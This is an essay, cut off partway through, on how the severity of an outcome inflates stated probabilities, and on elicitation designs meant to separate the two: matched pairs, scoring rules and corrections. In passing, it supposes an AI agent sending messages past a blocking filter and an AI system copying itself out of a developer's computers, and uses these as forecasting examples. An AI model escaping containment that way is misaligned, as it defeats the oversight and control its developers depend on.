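# Elicitation designs that separate judged probability from outcome severity

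## How the harm of an outcome enters its stated probability

Doctors, regulators and weather services often act on probabilities that other people supply, such as the chance that a tumour is malignant or that a river will flood. Psychologists and decision analysts call the process of getting these probabilities from people elicitation. In subjective expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action, good or bad, by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. Value and probability are separate inputs to this calculation, and Harris (2009), in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, notes that the theory becomes very hard to apply if one biases the other.

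People often seem to state a higher probability for a more harmful outcome, even when the evidence is the same. Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, call this the severity effect, and found it even among professional weather forecasters, though not equally in every country they studied. Researchers have proposed several elicitation designs that might remove the effect. These designs are ways of asking for forecasts, paying for them or correcting them afterwards.

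Suppose that on two mornings with identical skies a commuter believes there is a 5% chance of rain. On the first he is wearing an old coat, and when a housemate asks about the weather he says 5%. On the second he is leaving for a wedding in a hired suit, and he says 15%. His judged probability (p), the one he believes, is 5% on both days. His stated probability (r), the one he reports, rises from 5% to 15%. The severity effect is the rise in stated probability that comes from the harm of the outcome rather than from evidence about it. In this example it is 10 percentage points.

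A researcher might believe there is a 5% chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction this century, but tell a journalist 15% because she thinks too low a figure would encourage complacency, while too high a figure would lead to some unnecessary caution. This example has the same structure as the one about rain, but the housemate can look out of the window that afternoon and, over many such mornings, learn how far to discount the commuter's answers. The journalist has no such record. He also can't infer the researcher's p from her answer, because a colleague who believed the chance was 15% would give the same one.

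### Why a higher answer can be the better answer

Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, interprets the effect as a response to the unequal consequences of over- and underestimating, rather than as a plain error. Anyone estimating an uncertain quantity can miss in either direction, and one mistake often does more harm than the other. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that there is a "slight chance" of skin cancer. If the patient takes this to mean too low a probability, he may skip monitoring that would have saved his life, whereas too high an estimate only leads to some extra check-ups. With a slight chance of gastric disturbances, neither mistake matters much. So a patient who takes the phrase to mean a higher probability for cancer than for gastric disturbances is protecting himself against the more harmful mistake. Weber calls these unequal consequences an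 asymmetric loss function.

The same logic applies to estimates other than probabilities. Weber describes an experiment in which people judged the "true" value of a used car after hearing several estimates. Those acting for the buyer gave more weight to the low estimates, while those acting for the seller gave more weight to the high ones. In her illustration, a trusted mechanic values a car at $2,300 and a less expert uncle values it at $1,800. A buyer arrives at $2,025 and a seller at $2,275, though both have the same evidence and place the same trust in each adviser.

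Weber suggests that a person begins with a best guess and then imagines other values the probability might take. In her account, fear of the outcome biases them towards imagining higher values, which raises their answer without any deliberate exaggeration. She points to many studies of perception in which people adjust their answers to how bad different errors would be, with little effort and often without noticing.

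On this account, the effect requires some uncertainty about the quantity and a difference in harm between overstating and understating it. If either is missing, the effect should vanish. If overstating does more harm, the effect should reverse. Liefgreen and colleagues give a possible example, in which forecasters might understate the likelihood of a top-level weather warning because it is so expensive and disruptive. Somebody must also be able to act on the answer, or a wrong answer does no harm. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, take up this last point and find the effect for a controllable event.

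Weber also considers a rival explanation, that very bad outcomes draw more weight because they are more noticeable. Researchers could in principle tell the two apart. If costs drive the effect, changing the costs of error should change the answers. A display that redirects attention should change them, even with the costs fixed, if attention is responsible. Weber expects both to play some part. This matters for elicitation design because a method that changes what forecasters stand to lose might do little about an effect that comes from attention.

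A weakness of the account is that it depends on guesses about how bad it would be to overestimate or underestimate a probability. Weber expected very good outcomes to raise estimates too, because underestimating a good prospect can mean missing it. Harris found no such rise in four studies of positive outcomes, but considers this consistent with the account as well, since he sees neither error as worse than the other in those cases. Both readings are defensible, but the account cannot predict either result without an independent measure of how bad each error would be.

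### The size of the shift

Weber states her account of probability judgments in words. A short calculation makes it exact enough to use. Let w be the severity weight: how many times worse it is, for the person answering, to understate the probability than to overstate it. Suppose that the penalty for an error grows with its square. If the event happens, the ideal answer was 1, and the penalty is w(1 − r)². If it does not happen, the ideal answer was 0, and the penalty is r². The person believes the first case has probability p, so the expected penalty for answering r is

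p·w·(1 − r)² + (1 − p)·r²

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives (1 − p)·r = w·p·(1 − r), and solving for r gives

r = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

If a person believes a disaster has probability p and thinks understating that probability is w times as bad as overstating it, their best answer is p when w is 1 and higher than p when w is above 1. For example, when p is 5% and w is 10, the best answer is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%.

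In odds, the formula simplifies to r/(1 − r) = w × p/(1 − p), so a severity weight of 10 turns odds of 1 to 19 into 10 to 19. On the log-odds scale, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), multiplying the odds by w adds ln w. For w = 10 that is about 2.3, whatever the value of p. The same weight raises a belief of 0.1% to about 1%, and a belief of 50% to about 91%. These rises are equal in log-odds, although the first is less than one percentage point and the second is 41. This is the reason to measure severity effects in log-odds, at least if w is about constant across probabilities, an assumption that experiments could overturn.

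A logarithmic penalty, another common choice, gives exactly the same r as the squared penalty. But a penalty proportional to the error would push people to the ends of the scale. With p = 5%, the best answer would be 0% for any w below 19 and 100% for any w above it. Few people answer like that, so the squared and logarithmic penalties seem to describe people's answers better.

The formula also implies that people could agree about the evidence and still state different probabilities. If two forecasters both believe 5%, but one has a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 10, they will state 5% and 34%, and exchanging arguments about the evidence will not close the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a disagreement that looks similar. Specialists and superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting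 tournaments, gave probabilities for various threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, above all about long-run threats from AI, and four months of discussion with incentives to share good arguments did not materially change either side's views. Different severity weights could explain this, but so could different background knowledge or different views about which arguments to trust, and the lack of movement alone does not distinguish among these explanations.

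### Three places where severity can enter

The formula describes someone who believes the probability is p but reports a different number. Severity might equally have raised the belief itself. A person who has spent an hour imagining an extinction scenario may come to think it more probable, and report that belief honestly. Harris divides estimation into gathering evidence, forming an internal estimate, and reporting it. He argues that the effect could plausibly arise at either of the last two stages, and that it is difficult to tell which. Other people observe only the reported number, and someone who believes 5% and minimises the lopsided penalty reports the same number as someone who believes 34% and minimises a symmetric one.

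Severity can also affect a stated probability through the way people interpret a question or phrase. A listener may take "slight chance" to mean a different probability for a stomach upset than for cancer. This is partly reasonable, since stomach upsets are more common. In the research Weber reviews, most people gave the phrase a higher number for gastric disturbances for this reason, but those who thought the two complaints equally common in their own case gave a higher number for the more severe one. Harris discusses the proposal that doctors soften bad news out of politeness, with words like "possibly", and that patients, knowing this, adjust upwards. Doctor and patient may then both correctly understand that the probability is higher than the words suggest.

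A design may block one of these routes but not the others. Asking for an exact percentage instead of a phrase like "slight chance" removes the vagueness, but a frightened forecaster can still inflate the percentage. Rewarding accuracy gives that forecaster a reason to report their judged probability, p, but doesn't correct p if fear has already raised it.

### Counting the harm twice

Even if overstating a danger can be reasonable, it causes trouble when somebody uses the stated probability to make a decision. Harris gives an example in which getting wet has a value of −100 and carrying an umbrella has a value of −10. At those values, the umbrella is worth carrying if the chance of rain is above 10%. At 5% it isn't, because the expected loss from going without it is only 5. But suppose the forecaster, worried about the soaking, uses a weight of 10 and states 34%. The expected loss now appears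 to be 34, so the person using the forecast carries the umbrella. This calculation counts the harm of getting wet twice, once in the probability and once in the value of −100.

Regulators can let the severity of a harm raise their estimate of its probability. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence*, describe agencies that face two sets of assumptions about a hazard, one implying 1 case of cancer per 100,000 people and the other 1 per 10,000. They write that most agencies would use the higher figure "even if it were much less likely to be accurate." For ten million exposed people, the choice is between 100 expected cases and 1,000. An agency that uses the higher figure and then sets a high value on avoiding each case, because cancer is terrible, is being cautious twice. Money is limited, and *Responsible precautions for uncertain environmental risks* warns that overreaction to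 small, ambiguous risks can draw resources away from larger known ones.

Liefgreen and colleagues think perfectly calibrated forecasts would be best, but they accept that forecasters rarely have them and that leaning towards the less harmful mistake is a rational response to an uncertain estimate. An inflated warning may also save people who would have ignored a lower one. They object to inflation because warnings go to many different users. A hospital and a market trader should respond to a flood risk at different thresholds, and a forecast that keeps likelihood apart from severity lets each apply their own. A user who knew the forecaster's w could recover p by dividing the stated odds by it, but forecasters do not usually publish a w and probably could not say what theirs is.

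### What a design has to do

The main test of an elicitation design is whether it reduces the gap between the probabilities people state for severe and mild outcomes that are equally likely. This gap can be measured with a matched pair of questions that have the same evidence and the same true probability, and differ only in how much harm the outcome does. The remaining severity effect under a design is the log-odds of the severe answer minus the log-odds of the mild answer. For example, if people answer 5% to the mild question and 34% to the severe one, the gap is 2.3. A design that lowers the severe answer to 9.5% without changing the mild answer reduces the gap to 0.7, as if the severity weight on the odds had dropped from 10 to 2. A design that lowers both answers may leave the gap unchanged.

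An elicitation design should also add no new distortion. If everyone answered 50% to every question, severity would no longer affect the answers, but the answers would be worthless. The "1 in X" format also distorts answers, because people tend to read odds in that form as more likely than the same odds in other forms. *There is a 1 in 10 chance of catching Ebola* reports two experiments with 1,318 participants in which this bias and the severity bias were independent and additive, so severe outcomes in the "1 in X" format drew the greatest overestimates.

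An elicitation method also has to work on questions that will not resolve in time. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a domain with extreme stakes, slow feedback about accuracy and few good proxies for long-run outcomes. A method that depends on observing outcomes may work very well for next month's weather but be useless for human extinction.

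Five kinds of design might separate judged probability from severity. Matched pairs place a severe and a mild version of a question side by side, so an analyst can see the gap between the answers and correct for it. Payment for accuracy is meant to make honest reporting worth more to the forecaster than cautious exaggeration. Frequency and odds formats use counts, such as "how many in 1,000", to encourage people to think about cases instead of consequences. Separate questions about likelihood and badness let people signal danger without using their probability estimate to do it. Finally, an analyst can estimate a forecaster's bias from resolvable questions, those whose answers will be known soon enough to score, and adjust forecasts that nobody can check yet.

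## Matched pairs of severe and mild outcomes

Nobody can tell whether a new way of asking for forecasts has removed the severity effect without first measuring the effect. Suppose an organisation starts paying its forecasters for accuracy, and their average probability for an AI catastrophe falls from 10% to 4%. The payment may have stopped them from exaggerating, or it may have led them to neglect unlikely events. If the true probability is 10%, the new forecasts are worse. Because nobody knows the true probability, the fall doesn't show which explanation is right.

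A matched pair avoids this problem because the analyst needs two equally likely outcomes but does not need to know their probability.

### Building a pair

Suppose a courier's van failed to start on 6 of the last 100 mornings. Tomorrow it will carry either a kidney for a transplant or a box of office chairs. A random half of the participants read about the kidney, the other half read about the chairs, and everyone estimates the probability that the van won't start. The analyst converts each answer to log-odds, averages each group, and subtracts the chair average from the kidney average. If the averages are −2.2 for the kidney and −2.7 for the chairs, or about 10% and 6%, the gap is 0.5, which corresponds to a severity weight of about 1.6. Random assignment matters because people who would choose a question about transplants may be more anxious than people who would choose one about chairs.

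It is hard to change the harm without also changing the evidence. A participant might reason that a courier would service the van before carrying a kidney, which is a good reason to give a lower probability. The story could rule this out by saying that the firm assigns cargo only on the morning of the delivery.

The problem is worse with real events, because very bad events tend to be rarer than mild ones. Harris discusses a study in which radiographers overestimated the probability that a growth on a scan was a malignant tumour rather than a harmless cyst or a normal variation. The study does not show whether severity caused the overestimate, because malignant tumours are also rare, and people tend to overestimate low frequencies whether or not the event is harmful.

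Laboratory experiments can have a similar problem. In a 1965 experiment by Pruitt and Hoge, participants watched 24 flashes from two lights and estimated the probability that a particular light would flash next. They stood to gain or lose up to 50 cents if it did, and they gave higher probabilities when they stood to gain. Harris suggests they may have doubted that an experimenter would take their money. If so, the payoff was evidence about which light would flash, and the outcomes were not matched.

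An answer of exactly 0% has no log-odds, so the analyst must decide beforehand how to handle it. Replacing it with one in a quadrillion gives log-odds of about −34.5, and a single such answer in a group of 125 people who otherwise average −3 would lower the group's mean by 0.25. Comparing medians avoids this problem but is somewhat less precise.

### The orchard and the bomber

Harris addressed this problem by showing participants the probability on a screen. In his first study, they saw three grids of 2,236 coloured cells, too many to count in the time they had, with each cell representing an apple tree. In the severe version, a pesticide had made the fruit of the yellow trees fatally poisonous, and the farmer's young daughter often picked apples in the orchard. In the mild version, the yellow trees bore sour fruit. Both versions used the same grids, in which yellow cells made up less than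 5%, half, or more than 90% of the total. For each grid, participants estimated the chance that the daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose at random.

Harris's Cardiff thesis contains seven studies of this kind, all run online. The table's last column gives the share of variation between people that the manipulation explained, after setting aside the effects of any other manipulation.

| Study | Story | People analysed | What differed between groups | Result | Share explained |
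|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchard | 73 | Poisonous or sour apples | Higher for poisonous | 9% |
| 2 | Orchard, exact repeat | 100 | Poisonous or sour apples | Higher for poisonous | 4% |
| 3 | Orchard, new grids and closer wording | 227 | Poisonous or sour apples | Higher for poisonous | 2% |
| 4 | Bomber | 61 | City or empty fields | No clear difference | 0.1% |
| 5 | Bomber, with a grid on the map | 110 | City or empty fields | No clear difference | 0.4% |
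| 6 | Orchard, poisonous apples only | 192 | Farmer can or cannot act | Higher when he can act | 3% |
| 7 | Debris from training flights | 205 | Town or wasteland, and air force can or cannot act | Highest for the town when it can act | 2% for each |

It is hard to write a pair of stories that differ only in the harm. In the first two studies, only the severe story mentioned a pesticide or the farmer's worry about his daughter. Harris added both details to the mild story in the third study. The effect remained, but it explained less of the variation.

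The effects were small. The test statistics Harris reports imply that the severe story raised answers by roughly five percentage points in the first study and three in each of the next two. Near 50%, that is a gap of 0.1 to 0.2 in log-odds, or a severity weight of 1.1 to 1.2. Real forecasts could show much larger effects, since these participants were reading about an invented girl and could see the true proportion, but the orchard results don't support a weight as high as 10. The effects are also too small to show whether severity adds a constant amount in log-odds or in percentage points, because the two predictions differ by only a point or two.

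In the bomber story, a plane is running out of fuel and the pilot has to drop a bomb, which will land either in a river or on the ground beside it. The ground is a crowded city in one version and empty fields in the other. Participants gave about the same probability that the bomb would miss the river in both versions. Harris wondered whether the orchard's separate cells had encouraged people to think in frequencies, so he laid a grid over the map in the fifth study, but he still found no effect of severity.

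His explanation is that the farmer can still keep his daughter out of the orchard, whereas nobody can do anything about the bomb, so a wrong estimate does harm only in the orchard. The sixth study tests this directly. Everyone read about poisonous apples, but one group read that the farmer had no feasible way left to protect his daughter, while the other read that he wanted their estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence, which might also hurt her. The second group gave higher estimates, except for the grid that was almost entirely yellow. Harris argues that fear alone cannot explain the difference, because the harm was the same for both groups and people usually feel more fear when they have less control.

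Harris and colleagues published five of the seven studies, omitting the two with the bomber, and concluded that severity alone does not bias probability estimates. There is fairly good evidence that control increases the effect, but weaker evidence that the effect disappears without control. If the true effect in the bomber story had been as large as in the second orchard study, the fourth study would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting it, and the fifth slightly more than a one in two chance.

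The seventh study varied both severity and control, but the interaction between them was not statistically significant. Harris relies instead on a planned comparison, which found an effect of severity only when the air force could act. He reports this as F(1, 201) = 2.51 with p below 0.05, although that F gives a p of about 0.11. The 2.51 may be a t value printed as an F, which would make the result significant and fit the rest of the analysis. He also tested the whole predicted pattern, with one group above the other three, and the result was clearly significant. But separate effects of severity and control could produce much of that pattern without any interaction.

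Harris suspects that severity changed what people believed, not only what they reported. He cites a bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese in which participants bought and sold a used truck. On a form that the other side never saw, they estimated the worst price the other side would accept. These private estimates were still biased in their own favour, and when participants learned the true limits afterwards, some decided that the other side was lying. The experiment shows a bias towards good news, so it is only indirect evidence about severity.

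### Arousal and wishful thinking

Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposes that having a stake in an event is arousing, and that people mistake the arousal for a sign that the event is likely. This explanation does not depend on control. In four studies, one of them with soccer fans, he found that having a stake raised the stated probability of both desirable and undesirable events. If he is right, the bomb over the city should have seemed more likely than the bomb over the fields, and a very good outcome should raise the stated probability as much as a terrible one. An analyst could test this by adding a third version to the pair, with the same evidence and a very good outcome.

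The arousal account has not held up well. In *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, De Molière and Harris (2016) could not reproduce Vosgerau's results, and their meta-analysis of the attempts favoured the null hypothesis. Harris is also the main proponent of the rival account, which is based on the costs of error, so a replication by a group not committed to either account would be useful.

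Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) found the opposite of a severity effect in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, which poses a more serious challenge. In their first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. One of the two tilts carried a one in three chance of a mild but unpleasant electric shock within the next eight seconds. The shock depended on the pattern, not the answer, so participants could do nothing to avoid it.

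The experimenters switched which tilt carried the threat, so the same pattern was dangerous in some trials and safe in others. This makes a very clean matched pair because only the consequences changed. They measured wishful thinking as the percentage of safe patterns that people identified correctly minus the percentage of dangerous patterns they identified correctly. Scores could range from −100, for someone who always gave the frightening answer, to 100, for someone who always gave the comforting one.

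People identified patterns less accurately when those patterns were associated with shocks, which suggests wishful thinking. The result held in further online experiments that replaced shocks with losses of money and used other visual tasks, such as judging whether most of the dots on a screen were red or blue. The five experiments had 1,714 participants altogether. Larger losses made people report more anxiety but did not significantly increase wishful thinking. In the fifth experiment, people became pessimistic when the money was described as a gain instead of a loss.

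These findings can fit with Harris's. In the shock experiment, believing in the danger brought eight seconds of dread and no protection, so overestimating it was the worse mistake, which amounts to a severity weight below 1 and a negative gap. But participants in the bomber studies couldn't affect the outcome either, and their answers showed no clear gap. One difference is that the shock threatened the participants themselves, while the bomb threatened people in a story. An experiment that threatened participants and let half of them do something about it would help separate the effect of control from that of personal danger.

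In *The intervention bias*, Rigoli (2023) studied real social risks. He asked 200 people in South Africa about economic crisis, inequality and violent crime, and 200 people in the UK about these and four others, including climate change and war. They rated how likely each problem was, how bad it would be, and how much people's decisions could affect it. In both countries, those who thought the problems were worse, or more open to influence, also thought them more likely. The link with influence is surprising because a problem that society can prevent should, if anything, be less likely to happen.

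This fits Harris's account, but Rigoli did not randomise anything and notes that his data cannot establish causation. People with a gloomy outlook may rate every problem as both likely and terrible. In the UK sample, perceived badness had no significant relationship with probability for pandemics or war, arguably the most catastrophic risks on the list.

If control can change the size of the gap, and perhaps even its direction, a matched pair has to keep control the same in both versions. Each version should say whether anyone can act on the estimate, and an analyst studying warnings to governments should use stories in which someone can act on it.

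### Testing another design

A matched pair can also test the other designs. The analyst randomly assigns people to four groups. Two groups answer in the ordinary way, one about the severe outcome and one about the mild outcome, and the other two answer the same questions under the design being tested. The design has worked if it produces a smaller gap between the judged probabilities of the severe and mild outcomes. The table shows invented results for two designs.

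| | Severe outcome | Mild outcome | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 20% | 5% | 1.56 |
| Design A | 4% | 0.9% | 1.56 |
| Design B | 8% | 5% | 0.50 |

Design A divides the odds of both outcomes by six, so severity still raises the odds by the same factor as before. The probability of the severe outcome nevertheless falls from 20% to 4%, and the difference between the two outcomes falls from 15 percentage points to about 3. Someone who tested the design only on severe outcomes would wrongly conclude that it removes the severity effect. Design B lowers the severe answer less, but removes about two thirds of the gap. A design could also shrink the gap by raising the mild answer, so including some questions with known probabilities helps show whether accuracy has improved.

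This test needs a lot of people. Suppose that answers within each cell have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, and that there are n people per cell. The variance of each cell's mean is then 4/n. The change in the gap combines four means, so its variance is 16/n and its standard error is 4/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, the change must be about 2.8 standard errors. For a change of 1, this means

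2.8 × 4/√n = 1

which gives n of about 125 per cell, or 500 people in all. Detecting a gap of 1 under a single design takes only about 126 people in total. With 40 experts per cell, the smallest change the test could reliably detect is about 1.8, or a factor of six in the odds. A design that cut a severity weight from 10 to 3 would usually go unnoticed, since that is a change of only 1.2.

Studies of AI risk may need a larger sample. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk that Karger and colleagues report, 29 AI specialists gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Apart from two much lower answers, their estimates ranged fairly evenly from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, which suggests a standard deviation closer to 3. The test would then need about 280 people per cell, roughly ten times the number of specialists who answered.

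Two design changes can reduce the number of participants needed. Everyone could first answer a neutral forecasting question, so that the analyst can adjust for how high each person's probabilities tend to be. If answers to that question correlate at 0.7 with answers to the main one, the adjustment cuts the required sample roughly in half. Each person could also answer questions from several pairs, seeing the severe version of some and the mild version of others. Giving someone both versions of the same pair is riskier, because they may notice the comparison and give the same answer twice to be consistent.

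The cost of measurement is also the best argument against insisting on it first. An organisation could start asking separate questions about likelihood and severity now, for almost nothing. It seems reasonable to do so without waiting for a study of 500 people, as long as the organisation doesn't claim that its forecasts are free of the severity effect. Analysts could also run the test on members of the public, who are much easier to recruit, but a design that works for them might not work for specialists who have held a view on AI for years.

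### Pairs for nuclear war and AI

Existing forecasts can fail as matched pairs when they come from different groups of people, as forecasts of nuclear war show. The 2022 tournament defined a nuclear catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. A separate survey of superforecasters and a study of nuclear specialists defined it as more than 10 million deaths. The superforecasters in that survey, who were not the tournament's group, gave a 1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2045, and the specialists gave 5%. Using these answers as the mild half of a pair with the tournament's forecasts would mix differences between the groups with differences in severity.

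The worse of these two outcomes should be less likely, but nobody knows by how much. Every war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, but the destruction of a few large cities could kill 10 million without coming near 800 million. Even killing everyone in the United States and Russia would not reach 10% of humanity. If the worse outcome were truly 1,000 times less likely and people judged it only 100 times less likely, there would be a severity effect of about 2.3 in log-odds, but the analyst would see only that people had given it a much lower probability.

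The superforecasters' median for the larger catastrophe by 2050 has circulated as 0.01%, which would make the stated difference about a hundredfold. The figure for their median on nuclear extinction by 2050 is also 0.01%, so one of the two may be a mistake. Even if both are right, the comparison mixes different people and different end dates. People also often pay little attention to the size of a number in a question. If some forecasters read both thresholds as "a huge nuclear war", their answers will be too close together, which will look like a severity effect even if the number of deaths did not frighten them.

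A better pair for AI keeps the triggering event fixed and varies what follows from it. Suppose a company tests an AI agent behind a filter that should block it from sending messages to outside computers. A message got through in 12 of 400 earlier tests. The company plans one more test, in which any message that gets through will reach a particular outside computer. In the mild version, that computer runs a display screen in an empty shop, and the message would turn the screen off. In the severe version, the computer controls ventilators in a hospital, and the message would shut them off. Participants estimate the probability that a message gets through.

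The story needs more details to keep the evidence the same in both versions. Participants might think that the company would take more care with a hospital at the other end, or that an agent able to shut off ventilators must be more capable. So both versions should say that the agent, the filter and the message are the same as in the earlier tests, and that neither the company nor the agent knows what the outside computer does. To keep control the same, both should also say that an outside inspector will use the estimates to decide whether to stop the test.

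The same approach works without a known frequency. Forecasters could estimate the chance that an AI system copies itself out of a developer's computers by 2030, using two versions of the question in which any copy would run on machines that control either something trivial or something vital. Nobody knows the true probability, but it can be the same in both versions. This method does not work for extinction itself, because extinction has no mild version. It can measure the effect of severity on estimates for an early step towards catastrophe, but researchers would have to guess the effect for later steps, where the harm is part of the event.

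### Subtracting the gap

An analyst who has measured a gap could subtract it from the log-odds of real forecasts. If the gap is 1 in log-odds and a forecaster states 10%, the correction divides the odds by about 2.7 and gives a probability of about 4%. This would work well if everyone had the same severity weight, if the weight were the same in the experiment and the real forecast, and if people answered the mild question accurately.

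The last assumption fails in the orchard experiment. When fewer than 5% of the trees were bad, people who read about sour apples gave an average estimate of 13%. Subtracting the gap between the sour and poisonous estimates would remove the error that comes from severity, but the average estimate for poisonous apples would still be about 13%, which is much too high.

The severity effect also differs between people. Suppose one forecaster has no severity effect and another has an effect of 2, so the average is 1. Both state 10%. The first believes the probability is 10% and the second believes it is about 1.5%, but the correction gives 4% for both, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. The correction may still improve a group's average, but it makes some individual forecasts worse, and the analyst can't tell which ones. Estimating each forecaster's effect separately would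 require many pairs per person, although a record of resolved questions could help.

Sampling error makes the correction more uncertain. With 40 people in each of two groups and a standard deviation of 2, a measured gap of 1 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.9. Applying the measured gap corrects a 10% forecast to 4%, but publishing only that figure would hide most of the uncertainty, since the corrected value could be anywhere from under 2% to about 9%.

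Extrapolation is a bigger problem for AI catastrophe. A gap measured with hospital ventilators might be too small for extinction, which is a much greater harm. It might also have the wrong sign. A forecaster who thinks governments will listen to a warning has a reason to lean towards a high number, while one who thinks nothing can be done may lean towards a comfortingly low one, like the people waiting for a shock. Subtracting a positive gap would then move the second forecaster's answer further from the truth.

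Forecasters may also adjust their answers to offset the correction. A forecaster who knows that an analyst will divide their odds by 2.7, and who wants the published figure to be 10%, can state 23%. It is therefore safer to publish the original forecast next to the corrected one, along with the measured gap and the kind of pair it came from.

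## Paying forecasters for accuracy

Correcting a forecast afterwards doesn't remove the forecaster's reasons to exaggerate, but paying for accuracy can. According to Weber, people inflate the probability of a disaster because understating it seems worse to them than overstating it. If a forecaster's answer goes into an anonymous pool, nobody will act on it, and her only stake is a payment for accuracy, then an error in either direction costs her money and an inflated number protects nobody. Even if the outcome terrifies her, she can still do best by reporting her judged probability, p.

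Payment also has a fairly good record in laboratory experiments. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, cite several in which paid participants reported their beliefs better than unpaid ones, and in which payment rules that reward honesty worked better than rules that don't.

### Two rules that reward honesty

A proper scoring rule is a payment whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports p, provided only the score matters to her. The most popular one is the quadratic or Brier rule, which takes its second name from a 1950 article by G. W. Brier on checking weather forecasts. With a top prize of $100, a forecaster who reports r receives 100 − 100(1 − r)² dollars if the event happens and 100 − 100r² dollars if it doesn't. She believes the event has probability p, so she expects to receive

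100 − 100·[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²]

Multiplying out the brackets and regrouping gives

100 − 100·p(1 − p) − 100·(r − p)²

Only the last term depends on her answer, and it is zero when r equals p. Any other answer costs her $100 times the square of the distance between r and p.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 5% chance of a flood. If she reports 5%, she gets $9.75 after a flood and $99.75 otherwise, for an expected payment of $95.25. If she reports 34%, the answer a severity weight of 10 would produce, she gets $56.44 after a flood and $88.44 otherwise. Her expected payment falls to $86.84, so exaggerating costs her $8.41 on average.

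The logarithmic rule gives a forecaster who reports probability r a score of ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) traces the rule to I. J. Good in 1952. If the forecaster's judged probability is p, the expected score is p·ln r + (1 − p)·ln(1 − r). Its derivative with respect to r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p, where the expected score is highest. The score is never above zero, so an organisation that uses it to pay people has to add a fixed sum.

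A payment that falls in direct proportion to the error is easier to explain, and Andersen and colleagues note that experimental economists like it for that reason. But it is not proper, because someone who wanted only to maximise expected earnings would report 0% for anything she thought less likely than not.

In practice, forecasters are unlikely to stop caring about the consequences of their answers because somebody pays them. A small extension of the earlier severity calculation shows what happens when they care about both. The penalty for a cautious forecaster was w(1 − r)² if the event happened and r² if it didn't. Suppose a Brier payment adds k(1 − r)² and k·r² to these, where k is the size of the payment relative to the harm she sees in overstating the danger. The two penalties become (w + k)(1 − r)² and (1 + k)r², so she answers as if her severity weight were

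(w + k) / (1 + k)

Suppose that w is 10 and that she would pay $1,000 to avoid being certain of a disaster that never comes. A $100 prize makes k equal to 0.1, which lowers her weight only to 9.2 and the gap between severe and mild answers from 2.3 to 2.2 in log-odds. A $1,000 prize lowers the weight to 5.5 and the gap to 1.7, and it takes $8,000 to lower the weight to 2. Payment always helps in this calculation, but very little when it is small relative to the stakes. Lowering the stakes works as well as raising the pay, so an organisation with little money might do better to keep individual forecasts anonymous than to double the prize.

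### Risk aversion and two repairs

The derivation assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average payment, but most people also care how much it varies. Under the $100 Brier rule, an answer of 5% pays $99.75 if the event doesn't happen and $9.75 if it does, while an answer of 50% pays $75 either way. Andersen and colleagues describe 50% as a magnet for risk-averse people. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) gives an example in which a moderately risk-averse person who believes the probability is 30% does best to report 34%, and one who believes it is 70% does best to report 66%.

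The pull is proportionally stronger for rare events. If someone values money in proportion to its square root, $100 is worth only twice as much to her as $25. When she believes a flood has a 5% chance, her best answer is about 10.5%, more than double her actual belief, even if she has no concern about floods.

This distortion raises the answers to both halves of a matched pair, so it doesn't create a severity effect on its own, but it can make an existing one look smaller. Suppose fear has raised a group's belief about the severe outcome to 10%, while their belief about the mild one is 5%, a gap of 0.75 in log-odds. If everyone has the square-root attitude to money, they will report about 16.6% and 10.5%, and the gap will shrink to 0.53. The payment would seem to have removed nearly a third of the severity effect, even though it had only pushed both answers towards 50%.

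*Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality* (Schlag and van der Weele, 2013) proves that payments that depend only on the report and the outcome cannot elicit a probability from people whose attitudes to risk are unknown. The payer observes the outcome but knows neither the forecaster's belief nor her attitude to risk.

One fix is to pay forecasters in lottery tickets. Hossain and Okui named their version the binarized scoring rule in 2013, but the idea goes back to a 1961 paper by C. Smith. The forecaster reports a probability r that the event will happen. Once the outcome is known, the experimenter uses her Brier score to set her chance of winning a fixed prize, instead of converting the score into a sum of money. Her chance is 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happened and 1 − r² if it didn't. A computer then draws a random number to determine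 whether she wins the whole prize or nothing.

For example, a forecaster who reports 30% has a 51% chance of winning if the event happens and a 91% chance if it doesn't. If she believes 30%, her overall chance is 0.3 × 51% + 0.7 × 91%, or 79%, and no other report gives her a higher one. She can only win or lose, so however much she dislikes risk, she does best by maximizing her chance of winning. Harrison and colleagues show that this also holds for people who weight probabilities unevenly, as long as they always prefer a higher overall chance of winning and can combine the two stages, the event and the lottery, into one. In their experiment, paying in lottery tickets moved reports in the direction expected if it reduced the effect of risk aversion.

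The other fix is probability matching, which Karni described in 2009. Others had proposed similar methods earlier. The forecaster reports r, and a computer draws a number z between 0% and 100%. If z is no higher than r, she receives a bet that pays the prize if the event happens. If z is higher than r, she receives a lottery that pays the same prize with probability z.

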